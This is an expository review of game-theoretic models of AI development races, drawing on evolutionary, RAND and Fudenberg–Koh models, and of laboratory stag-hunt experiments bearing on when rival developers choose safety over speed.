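A regulator who does not know the disaster probability cannot tell whether a sanction will correct a dilemma or suppress development that benefits developers. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose penalising only developers who break a promise to be careful. Before a race, two developers can agree to play Safe throughout, and the agreement takes effect only if both sign. If a signer then plays Unsafe, its partner or an outside institution imposes a sanction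 that slows it down. A developer that refuses to sign can play Unsafe without penalty.

Each developer in the model follows one of five strategies. Two are to sign the agreement and keep it, with or without sanctioning a partner that breaks it. A third is to sign and cheat. The other two are to refuse to sign and always play Safe, or to refuse and always play Unsafe.

A developer that signs honestly plays Safe if its rival signs too, but plays Unsafe if its rival refuses. Leaving aside cheaters and the small cost of signing, both the worked stag hunt and the worked prisoner's dilemma then become:

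| Developer's own decision | Rival signs | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 12 | 7 |
| Refuse and play Unsafe | 7 | 7 |

A developer loses nothing by signing if its rival refuses, and gains 5 if its rival also signs. The agreement removes the payoff of being the only careful developer, which is what makes the risk-dominant outcome differ from the efficient one. It also lets a population already at Unsafe leave it, because a developer willing to sign does not have to become careful alone.

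In a short race, two signers earn 1/2 each and every other pairing in the table earns q/2, where q is (1 − p_r)s as before. Imitation therefore favours signing whenever q is below 1, which is exactly when developers earn more from mutual Safe than from mutual Unsafe. With s = 1.5, the boundary value of p_r falls from 0.78 to 0.33, and the dilemma zone disappears.

This result requires a penalty that deters cheating. Two signers face the original choice between Safe and Unsafe, but with a fine for Unsafe, so the earlier fines apply to them. In the worked prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 2 makes keeping the agreement an equilibrium, but honest signers are risk-dominant against cheaters only if the penalty exceeds 3. Without a penalty, signing would be as uninformative as the promise in Aumann's argument.

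The simulations broadly agree with these calculations. Han and colleagues use s = 1.5 and a penalty that cuts the cheater's speed by 1 and its partner's by either 0.3 or 1. The most common developers are those who openly refuse to sign and play Unsafe at low disaster probabilities, signers who sanction cheats in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and those who play Safe without signing at higher probabilities. When the penalty slows both developers equally, some cheaters survive, but Unsafe play in the dilemma zone is still less common than when nobody can opt out of sanctions.

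Institutional penalties give similar results. Halving them from 1 to 0.5 weakens their effect in the dilemma zone. The model omits the institution's spending on finding and penalising breaches. It also assumes that monitoring works quickly, although delays can change what an agreement achieves.

The simulations also cover only agreements between two developers. If an agreement among five needs every signature, one refusal returns all five to Unsafe. If it binds those who sign even if others refuse, the signers again compete with a rival that plays Unsafe.

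### Whether over-regulation harms anyone else

The case against penalising every careless developer rests on the claim that carelessness is sometimes better for society. The paper on sanctions and rewards acknowledges that AI risks can fall on users, but its measure of social benefit, like the baseline model's, includes only developers' payoffs.

In the low-risk example, sanctions leave developers 11% worse off, but they can still be beneficial overall once harm to outsiders is counted. As before, suppose outsiders lose L units for every unit that a developer loses in a disaster. At a disaster probability of 0.25 and s = 1.5, mutual Safe is better overall if L exceeds 1/3. If outsiders would also gain as much as developers from a success, L has to exceed 2/3. Without those gains, but at a disaster probability of 0.05, L has to exceed about 5.7.

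Penalties can lead to over-regulation when disasters are unlikely or mostly hurt the developer responsible, as when a company loses money on a failed product. This objection to penalties is weaker when one accident could injure many people. In a short race, carelessness is beneficial only because it brings the technology sooner, so penalising it delays the technology but does not reduce the prize. The harm from the delay depends on the value of having the technology earlier.

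The same objection applies to voluntary commitments. Developers sign only when mutual Safe is better for them, so in the short race with s = 1.5 they refuse at any disaster probability below 0.33. If L = 9 and outsiders gain nothing from a success, mutual Safe is better overall at any probability above 0.03. Between 0.03 and 0.33, developers in a voluntary scheme can therefore choose an outcome that is efficient for them but harmful overall. A fine on every careless developer could prevent this, but that would count as over-regulation under Han and colleagues' welfare measure.

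### Regulators, users and trust

Han and colleagues point out that a developer usually cannot profit from a vaccine until a regulator is satisfied that it is safe, whereas the winner of an AI race can often release its product straight away. Suppose a regulator refuses a careless winner's product with probability v, and nobody then gets the prize. Imitation selects Safe if (1 − v)q is below 1/3. At s = 1.5 and a disaster probability of 0.6, v has to exceed 44%. Mutual Unsafe remains an equilibrium unless refusal is certain, because a careful developer still gets nothing against a careless rival. Letting the careful developer collect the prize after a refusal would give it a direct reason to stay careful.

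Users can also deny a careless developer its prize by refusing to adopt its product. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) describes a game in which users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers decide whether to comply with regulations, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. A user gets a benefit from a compliant system and ε times that benefit from a non-compliant one, where ε can be negative. If not adopting is worth zero, a user should adopt only when the chance of compliance exceeds −ε/(1 − ε). This threshold is 50% if a non-compliant system does as much harm as a compliant one does good, and 90% if it does nine times as much.

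Users' losses can thus hurt developers by lowering demand, but only if users know whom to trust. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) cites an earlier result that safe development and effective regulation required users to base their trust in developers on how effective regulators were. It adds journalists and other commentators, who can act as informal regulators by investigating developers and giving users information they would otherwise lack. Even well-informed bystanders can't influence developers through demand, because they never use the product.

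Trust can weaken these checks. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between users and developers and defines trust as reduced monitoring. It warns that users' and developers' incentives can let companies shift increasing risks onto users. For example, suppose a careless developer in the worked stag hunt is fined 10 if a user's check exposes it. If users check 40% of the time, the expected fine is 4, and Safe is dominant. If years of good conduct lead users to check only 5% of the time, the expected fine falls to 0.5, and mutual Unsafe is risk-dominant again.

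## Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt: models of developers who plan ahead

The developers in the evolutionary model copy whoever has earned more. A government or a large company is more likely to ask what its rival will do and how the rival will respond. People who reason about AI races this way disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Risk dominance matters only if the race is a stag hunt, since a prisoner's dilemma has just one equilibrium.

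### What a lone racer expects to gain

Abraham, Kavner and Moon's RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) models two countries trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. These correspond to Safe and Unsafe.

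The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the baseline country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Whenever at least one country accelerates, both bear a shared cost, written here as K, for the added risk of catastrophe.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but the country also loses K by accelerating. If the gain is larger than K, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If K is larger, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. The title of their report describes only one of these two cases.

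With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain from accelerating alone is 2. Three values of K then give three different situations:

| Shared cost K | a | b | c | d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 | Stag hunt, mutual Unsafe risk-dominant |
| 5 | 6 | −1 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt, mutual Safe risk-dominant |

Abraham and colleagues write that mutual baseline development is as stable as mutual acceleration once the shared cost, K, exceeds the gain. Both are then equilibria, but mutual baseline development is risk-dominant only when K is more than twice the gain. The gain divided by K is how confident a country needs to be that its rival will choose baseline development before it does the same. If the gain is 2, this threshold is 67% when K = 3 and 40% when K = 5.

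Whether the game can be a stag hunt depends on how K arises. A country that holds back avoids K only if its rival holds back too, so K works like the bonus for mutual safety in the earlier breakdown of payoffs. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one. If each accelerating country subtracted its own K from both countries' payoffs, that bonus would disappear, and no value of K would produce a stag hunt.

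The argument that the race is a stag hunt assumes that a disaster would kill the winner along with everyone else. Suppose two sides each choose whether to build a superintelligent AI or pause. Each side gets 0 if neither builds, 1 if it wins, −1 if it loses, and −9 if there is a disaster. A side that builds alone wins unless there is a disaster. If both build, they are equally likely to finish first.

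If winning is worth 1 and disaster −9, a lone builder facing a 5% chance of disaster expects 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. This is better than the 0 it would get from a mutual pause, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 15% chance, the lone builder expects 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.5, and pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses. The game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. More generally, if a disaster is N times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + N), which is 50% if the two are equally large and 1% if a disaster is 99 times as bad.

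Supporters of this view conclude that a treaty to pause would mainly need verification, since a side that is sure its rival will comply has no reason to cheat. But at a 15% chance of disaster, a side would need to be 63% confident that its rival will pause before pausing became the better choice, so building is still risk-dominant. Pausing becomes risk-dominant only when the chance of disaster exceeds 18%.

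How bad it is to lose affects this second boundary but not the first. A lone builder cannot lose to its rival, so the risk of losing never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make pausing alone more dangerous. If losing is worth −3 instead of −1, the chance of disaster has to exceed 25% before pausing is risk-dominant. Someone who fears a rival's victory can therefore accept that the race is a stag hunt and still have a strong reason to race.

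The models differ on whether a developer expects to do better by racing while its rival holds back than by holding back together. If so, the developer is in a prisoner's dilemma. The answer depends on how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be, how much winning is worth, and what happens if both hold back. In the RAND model, AGI arrives even then, so each country keeps an even chance of winning, whereas in the pause model nobody wins unless somebody builds, so a lone builder has more to gain.

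Both arguments also assume that the two sides agree about the risk. Suppose one side puts the chance of disaster at 5% and the other at 15%. Building is dominant for the first side. The second would pause if the first did, but if it knows the first side's estimate, it expects the first to build, and so does better to build too. Both sides would still prefer a mutual pause to both building. A single sceptic can therefore produce the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma, even though the other side's payoffs are those of a stag hunt.

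### Letting rivals respond

In the games so far, each side chooses once. Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds. In each round, AGI may arrive and end the race. If it does not, both countries collect an interim return and choose again. They can agree that both will follow the baseline strategy until either accelerates, and that both will then accelerate permanently.

When K = 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if they choose once. Suppose instead that they choose repeatedly, that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given round, and that interim returns are the same under both strategies. A country that breaks the agreement gets 7 if AGI arrives in that round. Otherwise its rival accelerates from the next round on, and the country that broke the agreement gets 5. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.2, less than the 6 it would get by keeping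 the agreement.

Mutual acceleration from the start is also an equilibrium, so the countries now have a stag hunt between two long-term strategies. A country that begins with restraint and meets a rival that always accelerates expects a payoff of 4.8, compared with 5 from accelerating at once. It needs to be only 20% confident that its rival will start with restraint for restraint to be the better choice. If the chance of AGI in each round is 40%, the required confidence rises to 80%, and if the chance is 50% or more, no level of confidence is enough.

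Abraham and colleagues likewise find that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. They add that a threat to respond works only if countries can detect that a rival has accelerated. A round in this game is in effect the time a country needs to notice and react, so slower detection gives the rival more time before others respond.

In the static models of Stuart Armstrong and colleagues (2016) and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), developers decide once how much safety to give up for speed, so they cannot observe a rival's choice and respond to it.

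### When stopping is irreversible

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) treat observation as the central problem. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and each keeps earning from what it has built. The model formalises the public position of some AI executives that they would slow down if their rivals did.

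The game can change during a race. While the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, a firm prefers to keep developing regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high enough, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. So two observers could disagree about which game AI developers are playing because they disagree about how far the race has gone.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends by a certain point in every equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh find this limit by asking when a firm would stop if its rival's technology stayed frozen at its current level. The firm gains from further progress at some proportional rate, and it risks losing everything at the hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time. It stops when the hazard rate reaches the rate of gain.

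Suppose both firms are still developing at this ceiling. If one stops, the other sees it immediately and stops too, because further progress is not worth the risk against a rival that has stopped. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping. Continuing cannot be better, because it would not be worth the risk even if the rival had stopped, and the rival is still improving. The argument also works for more than two firms, since each one that stops can expect the others to follow until the last has no reason to continue.

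Rivalry still leads firms to go further than one firm would alone. In one of the paper's examples, the firms split a prize according to their technologies, and the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially. With moderate rivalry, further progress raises the profit of two firms that are level at a rate of 0.8, so the ceiling comes after about 3.5 units of time, when the hazard rate has reached 0.8. A firm whose rival had never left the starting point would stop after about 1.9 units, at a hazard rate of 0.43. Every equilibrium lies between these two points. A disaster can happen before the firms reach the ceiling, so the ceiling does not make the race safe. There is no ceiling if the hazard rate never catches up with the gain from progress.

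### Slow news

The incentive to stop first changes when a rival takes time to learn that a firm has stopped. During the delay, the rival keeps improving and taking the firm's business, and the risk of disaster continues. Fudenberg and Koh model the delay as random, with an average length that both firms know.

Their main numerical example starts at a point where stopping together is already best. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, the hazard rate is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. The discount rate is lower than the model formally requires, but the risk of disaster keeps the payoffs finite. Measured in multiples of current profit, these are:

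| Course of play | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| Both firms race forever | 1.18 |
| One firm stops and its rival never does | 0.74 |

If the average delay is longer than 15 units of time, racing forever is an equilibrium, and disaster is certain in the end. Each firm would get more than eight times as much if both stopped, but neither gains by stopping first. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, so slow detection produces a stag hunt. Detection has to be very slow in this example because a continuing race would bring disaster after one unit of time on average. If the technology is less dangerous, a shorter delay can make endless racing an equilibrium. At a hazard rate of 0.6, an average delay of 7 units is enough.

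With faster detection, every equilibrium in the example ends the race in finite time. But each firm would rather be the second to stop, so they may both wait. When the average delay is 0.1, stopping second is worth 9.5 and stopping first 8.9. Each firm loses about 7.5 per unit of time while both continue, so it isn't worth waiting long to gain 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling shrinks at least in proportion to the delay when detection is fast enough.

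### Trust in a rival that may never stop

The results above assume that both firms know the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for doubt. Each firm is rational with some probability, which they treat as the level of trust, and otherwise it never stops, whatever it sees. With the same payoffs as before and an average delay of about 3.3 units, there are three regions:

| Probability that the rival is rational | Equilibrium outcomes for rational firms |
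|---|---|
| Below 7% | Both race forever |
| 7% to 26% | Both stop at once, or both race forever |
| Above 26% | Both may stop at once, and certain endless racing is no longer an equilibrium |

In the lowest region, two rational firms race to disaster although both would rather stop together, much as slight doubts undo cooperation in global games. In the highest region, a firm that expected endless racing would gain by stopping first, because its rival is likely enough to follow. Endless racing can still occur there, but when the odds that a rival is rational are twice the upper threshold, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 25%.

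Faster detection lowers the upper threshold, because a firm that stops first spends less time exposed before a rational rival follows. It also raises the lower threshold, because a firm loses less by waiting. A firm that expects its rival to stop now can stop too, or it can keep developing until it has proof that the rival has stopped. If the rival does stop, the firm loses 5.6 by waiting for proof when the average detection delay is 3.3 units, but only 3.1 when the delay is 1 unit. If the rival turns out to be irrational, the firm is better off having waited, because it could not have reversed a decision to stop.

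As a result, better monitoring can first destroy early stopping and then restore it. Consider firms that each put the probability of a rational rival at about 8%, or odds of 0.09:

| Average delay in detection | Outcome at 8% trust |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 units | Both firms can stop at once in equilibrium |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 units | Every equilibrium is endless racing |
| Less than 0.56 units | One firm can stop first and a rational rival follows |

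If trust is too low, faster detection cannot prevent a ruinous race. In the example, when the probability that a rival is rational is below about 5%, the firms race to ruin in every equilibrium, even if detection is immediate.

The lower trust threshold has the same form as the belief threshold in a stag hunt. For a delay of 3.3 units, a firm that stops gets a = 10 if the two firms stop together and b = 0.74 if its rival never stops. A firm that waits for proof gets c = 4.44 if the rival has stopped and d = 1.18 if the rival never stops. The earlier formula then gives a threshold of 7%.

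The belief threshold concerns what the rival will do, while the trust threshold concerns what kind of rival it is. Trust limits how confident a firm can be that its rival will stop now. At 5% trust, the firm cannot reach the 7% confidence it needs. At 20% trust it can, but only if it also expects a rational rival to stop. When trust is above the lower threshold, restraint is therefore a possible equilibrium but not the only one.

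Fudenberg and Koh do not propose a rule for choosing between the two equilibria in the middle region. The half-and-half test can provide one if each rational firm must either stop at once or race until it sees that its rival has stopped. Racing is then risk-dominant when trust is between 7% and 11%, and stopping is risk-dominant between 11% and 26%. To stop, a firm needs to be 62% confident that a rational rival will also stop if trust is 10%, but only 11% confident if trust is 20%. These thresholds are low because stopping together is much more valuable than racing in the example, and there is no evidence that real developers' payoffs differ by as much.

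### Slowing down without stopping

AI developers can slow down and speed up again, but the model in *Racing to Ruin* doesn't allow this. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each of two firms choose any speed between zero and a maximum of one, and change it at any time. The capability frontier is the level of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g, below the firms' maximum. The hazard rate is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, it is positive and may rise with the gap between the two.

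A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always develop at full speed, with pacing. Under pacing, two firms with equal capability at the safety threshold stay on the threshold by developing at speed g. If one firm is behind, it develops at full speed to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait.

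Racing instead of pacing raises both firms' speed by 1 − g. Since each unit of joint progress raises profit by α − β, profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). The price is the risk of disaster. To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard as the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the safety threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, possibly rising, rate. Pacing is an equilibrium if

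effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Racing is an equilibrium if the effective hazard is at most (1 − g)α. This upper limit comes from a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races. By slowing to speed g until the rival catches up, the leader keeps the frontier at the safety threshold for a while. It avoids the hazard and gives up growth in its own profit at a rate of (1 − g)α. With g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the limits are 0.10 and 0.15:

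| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Racing only |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

None of these ranges is a prisoner's dilemma for two firms that start level at the safety threshold. Below 0.10, both firms gain more from racing than from pacing, so more trust between them would not slow them down, though harm to the public could still justify doing so. Once both gain more from pacing, they can sustain it, because each sees immediately when the other speeds up and can respond.

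Faster progress in safety favours pacing, because a firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits fall to 0.04 and 0.06. A higher hazard also favours pacing.

Firms may also be too far past the safety threshold for pacing to be worthwhile. With a constant hazard rate of 0.12 above the threshold and a discount rate of 0.3, pacing from the threshold is worth 5 times current profit and racing is worth 4.5. But once two equally capable firms are more than about 0.23 units of capability above the threshold, they lose more than they gain by waiting for safety to catch up, so under the pacing strategies they race forever. At full speed, they get that far above it in less than half a unit of time.

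If the hazard and the discount rate are both low enough compared with α, each firm does better in another equilibrium, where they take turns at risky development, than it does by pacing.

### What selects an outcome when progress is hidden

In the range where both equilibria exist, both firms prefer pacing, but Fudenberg and Koh give no criterion for predicting which equilibrium the firms will reach. They do show why one firm cannot bring about pacing alone. In an example with other parameters, two level firms would each get 0.4 by pacing. Against a rival that races throughout, a firm with a small lead gets 0.345 by racing immediately and 0.340 by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing. Pacing first lowers the leader's payoff by only 1.5%, but it brings no lasting benefit against such a rival.

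How much a firm loses by trying pacing depends on how soon it can see that its rival is racing. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model to capabilities that stay hidden inside a firm until it deploys them after a fixed lag. Profit and risk come only from deployed technology. A firm can therefore speed up secretly, build a lead before its rival responds, and keep that lead afterwards. Pacing cannot be an equilibrium at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower limit, and it can be one at every lag if the effective hazard is at or above the upper limit. If the effective hazard is between the two limits and the hazard rate never reaches the upper limit, pacing is an equilibrium only when the lag is short enough.

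Their payoffs also make it possible to apply risk dominance, which they do not do themselves. Let each firm choose between racing from the start and pacing until it sees that its rival has raced, after which it races too. With the values used above and a hazard rate of 0.12, mutual pacing is worth a = 5 and mutual racing is worth d = 4.55 at every lag. The other two payoffs change:

| Lag before deployment | Pacing against racing (b) | Racing against pacing (c) | Belief threshold for pacing |
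|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.38 | 4.60 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 4.23 | 4.65 | 47% |
| 1 | 3.98 | 4.75 | 70% |
| 2 | 3.58 | 4.93 | 93% |
| 3 | 3.31 | 5.08 | None is enough |

Pacing is risk-dominant when the lag is shorter than about 0.54 units. Between 0.54 and 2.4 units, both equilibria exist but racing is risk-dominant. With a longer lag, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The technology's value and danger are the same in every row, so how long firms can hide their progress is enough to determine which game they are in.

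The lag that firms can tolerate also depends heavily on the hazard rate. Pacing is an equilibrium for lags of up to 1.1 units at a hazard rate of 0.11, and up to 7.5 units at 0.14. Firms that disagree modestly about the risk could therefore disagree about whether pacing is sustainable.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the company. Shorter detection lags always help in their model, whereas faster detection can do harm in *Racing to Ruin*. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops beside an irrational rival can never resume, so it has good reason to wait for proof before stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms are rational, and a firm that finds its rival racing can speed up again, although it has lost some ground. Monitoring is therefore most likely to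 help when the restraint it supports is easy to reverse.

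## Laboratory experiments on stag hunts and repeated dilemmas

In theory, two developers often face one efficient equilibrium and one risk-dominant equilibrium, with no agreed way of choosing between them. Economists have given the same choice to volunteers, mostly students, who play for money. The subjects hear nothing about technology or safety, and their actions have neutral labels such as A and B. Researchers call the action in the efficient equilibrium "stag" and the other "hare". These correspond to Safe and Unsafe, so a, b, c and d keep their earlier meanings.

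### Choices without messages

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, ran the first experiment on the stag hunt itself, with these payoffs in points:

| Player's own action | Other player chooses stag | Other player chooses hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1,000 | 0 |
| Hare | 800 | 800 |

Choosing stag is better only for a player who is more than 80% confident that the other player will choose it too. Thirty subjects played 22 rounds without communicating, and each played every other subject in their session twice. They chose stag 28% of the time in the first 11 rounds. In the last 11, no pair reached the efficient outcome, in which both choose stag.

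The same team had already found coordination failures in related games. *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games* (Ross, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) also reports that changing the payoffs of a dominated action, one that a player always does better to avoid, can change which equilibrium people reach. The paper suggests that players initially think the other person might cooperate even when cooperating is dominated.

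Later experiments gave more varied results. Dal Bó and colleagues reanalysed seven of them along with the 1992 experiment. The eight experiments had 970 subjects in total, none of whom could communicate. Each row below is one game from one experiment.

| Belief threshold for stag | Subjects | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 40 | 52% | 0% |
| 75% | 20 | 50% | 0% |
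| 75% | 40 | 47% | 20% |
| 69% | 90 | 73% | 53% |
| 67% | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 33% | 96 | 91% | 96% |
| 33% | 10 | 90% | 100% |

Stag is risk-dominant only in the last two games, and nearly everyone chose it there. In the games where hare is risk-dominant, the share of subjects choosing stag in round 8 ranged from 0% to 90%. Across all eight experiments, subjects were 27 percentage points more likely to choose stag in round 1 if it was risk-dominant, and 46 points more likely in round 8. The effect of risk dominance therefore grows with experience, but many subjects still choose the action that is not risk-dominant.

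### Varying the belief threshold

Most of these earlier games had thresholds between 67% and 80%, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran an experiment that covered a wider range. Seventy students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once, for 15 rounds, with a new partner in each round. Mutual stag always paid 90 points and mutual hare 60, while b ranged from 10 to 40 and c from 25 to 85. Eight of the games show the pattern:

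| c (hare against stag) | b (stag against hare) | Belief threshold for stag | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 10 | 44% | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 30 | 55% | 56% | 36% |
| 65 | 20 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

Subjects generally choose stag more often when the threshold is lower, but the game with c = 85 and b = 40 is an exception. Risk dominance selects hare in this game, yet about half the subjects still chose stag at the end, more than in a game where stag was risk-dominant. The exception matters because the game closely resembles the worked stag hunt. As a fraction of the gain from mutual hare to mutual stag, a player loses 0.17 by leaving mutual stag and 0.67 by leaving mutual hare, compared with 0.2 and 0.6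 in the worked game. Both partners have to choose stag to reach the efficient outcome, so if they choose independently, only about a quarter of pairs will reach it.

Stag did not always spread, even when it was risk-dominant. In the game with c = 25 and b = 10, stag's share rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports a game where one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet only half the subjects chose the strategy that led to it.

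Other groups played just one of the 16 games. When that game had c = 65 and b = 20, stag became common as subjects gained experience, even though hare was risk-dominant. When all 16 games were on the screen, 80% of subjects chose hare in that game by the end. To test whether the crowded screen had made the choice too complicated, Dal Bó and colleagues gave subjects a single game with five actions instead of two, but behaviour stayed much the same as in the two-action version. The surrounding games did affect choices. In round 1, subjects were more likely to choose stag in a game if its neighbours on the screen had lower thresholds. Rival developers also deal with one another outside the race, and what they learn there could affect what they expect inside it.

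Attitudes to risk had little effect. Another 70 subjects earned points that determined their percentage chance of winning $35, rather than points worth a fixed amount of money. A person who wants the $35 should then maximise expected points, however much they dislike risk. These subjects' choices differed significantly from the original group's in three of the 16 games in round 1 and in none by round 15. The experiment therefore does not support the models of risk-sensitive learners, in which aversion to risk can decide the long-run outcome.

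### Equal thresholds, unequal losses

Risk dominance depends only on the ratio between the two deviation losses. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) tested whether behaviour also depends only on this ratio by comparing three games with the same threshold of 80%. In each game, 64 subjects in eight sessions played 75 rounds with random partners. The rates below come from a reanalysis by Dal Bó and colleagues, which combines data from the first game with data from a later experiment that used the same relative payoffs. Both losses are again measured relative to the gain from moving from mutual hare to mutual stag.

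| Loss from leaving mutual stag | Loss from leaving mutual hare | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.36 | 75% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 70% | 55% |
| 2 | 8 | 53% | 31% |

Subjects chose stag less often when the loss from a wrong choice was larger relative to the shared gain. Under Harsanyi and Selten's third axiom, a larger shared gain has no effect if the deviation losses stay the same. The results suggest that people respond to the size of the gain, although the ratios don't distinguish a larger gain from smaller losses.

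Schmidt, Shupp and colleagues (2003), in *Playing safe in coordination games*, varied risk dominance and payoff dominance separately. Groups of 40 subjects each played one of four games for eight rounds, and no subject met the same partner twice. The threshold was 50% in two of the games, so neither equilibrium was risk-dominant, and 75% in the other two. In round 8, about 90% of subjects chose stag at the 50% threshold (a figure that includes ten subjects from another experiment), compared with 20% in one of the games with a 75% threshold.

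In that game, the relative losses were 0.5 and 1.5. In the other, they were twice as large, yet 56% of subjects chose stag in round 8 in the data Dal Bó and colleagues pooled from it and two more experiments with the same relative payoffs. This is the opposite of the pattern in the three games with a threshold of 80%. Differences in the experiments' matching rules may explain it. In Battalio and coauthors' sessions, each subject met each of the seven others about 11 times on average. Dal Bó and colleagues find that, at a threshold of 80%, stag was more common in experiments where pairs met more often. A few developers who interact repeatedly may therefore do better than a series of strangers.

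### Group size and history

Group size affected results in the minimum-effort game, which Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested. Each player chooses an effort level, pays for it, and receives a benefit that depends on the lowest effort in the group. Any level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, but everyone is best off at the highest level. Charness reports that small groups whose members stayed together converged on the efficient outcome, while large groups failed to coordinate. Dal Bó and colleagues describe a strong tendency for players in such games to settle quickly on the lowest effort.

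An example with two effort levels shows why group size matters. Suppose the benefit of high effort is twice its cost, but a player gets that benefit only if everyone else also chooses high effort. High effort is worthwhile if the chance that all the others choose it is above 50%. With one partner, a player has to be 50% confident in that person. With 14 others who choose independently, the player has to be 95% confident in each. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) also attributes the pattern to uncertainty about what others will do, and argues that traditional refinements of Nash equilibrium don't explain it.

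Two variations on a related game, where payoffs depend on the group's median choice, made efficient play more common. In one, which Charness describes, players first bid in an auction for the right to take part. Groups then moved strongly towards the efficient outcome, which they never did without the auction. Players may infer from a high price that the others expect to do well, though the auction may also select the more optimistic players. In the other variation, the experimenters changed the payoffs so that players would lose money unless the group coordinated on a high choice. Groups moved towards higher choices when everyone knew that everyone faced this change. On this evidence, developers might find restraint easier if a careless race would leave them worse off than not competing, but shared knowledge of that loss seems essential.

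The same game can also turn out differently in different groups. In the eight sessions of the Battalio game with losses of 0.2 and 0.8, the share choosing stag in round 8 ranged from one subject in eight to seven in eight. An early run of hare gives players reason to expect more hare, so a group can get stuck on it. But a group with a bad history might also contain more cautious people, who would have chosen hare anyway. *How large looms the ghost of the past* uses random assignment to separate these explanations. It finds that history matters, but less than the differences between naturally formed groups suggest, partly because those groups differ in their attitudes to risk. This result gives risk attitudes a larger role than the lottery experiment did.

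### Promises before and after the choice

Aumann argued that a promise to choose stag carries no information if the speaker would benefit from being believed whether or not they plan to keep it. Charness tested this with 252 people in Barcelona, pairing them at random within groups of six in each of ten rounds. In some treatments, one member of each pair sent a written message saying which action they intended to choose.

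All three stag hunts had a = 90, c = 80 and d = 70, so a player choosing hare did better if the partner chose stag, as Aumann's argument requires. They differed in b, which was 50, 10 or 0, giving thresholds of 67%, 86% and 88%. Charness also ran one treatment in which speakers chose their action before writing the message, and another that replaced the stag hunt with a prisoner's dilemma (a = 90, b = 10, c = 120, d = 70).

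| Treatment | Messages promising stag | Choices of stag | Pairs that both chose stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | – | 35% | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message then choice | 95% | 91% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice then message | 82% | 47% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message then choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, "stag" means the cooperative action.

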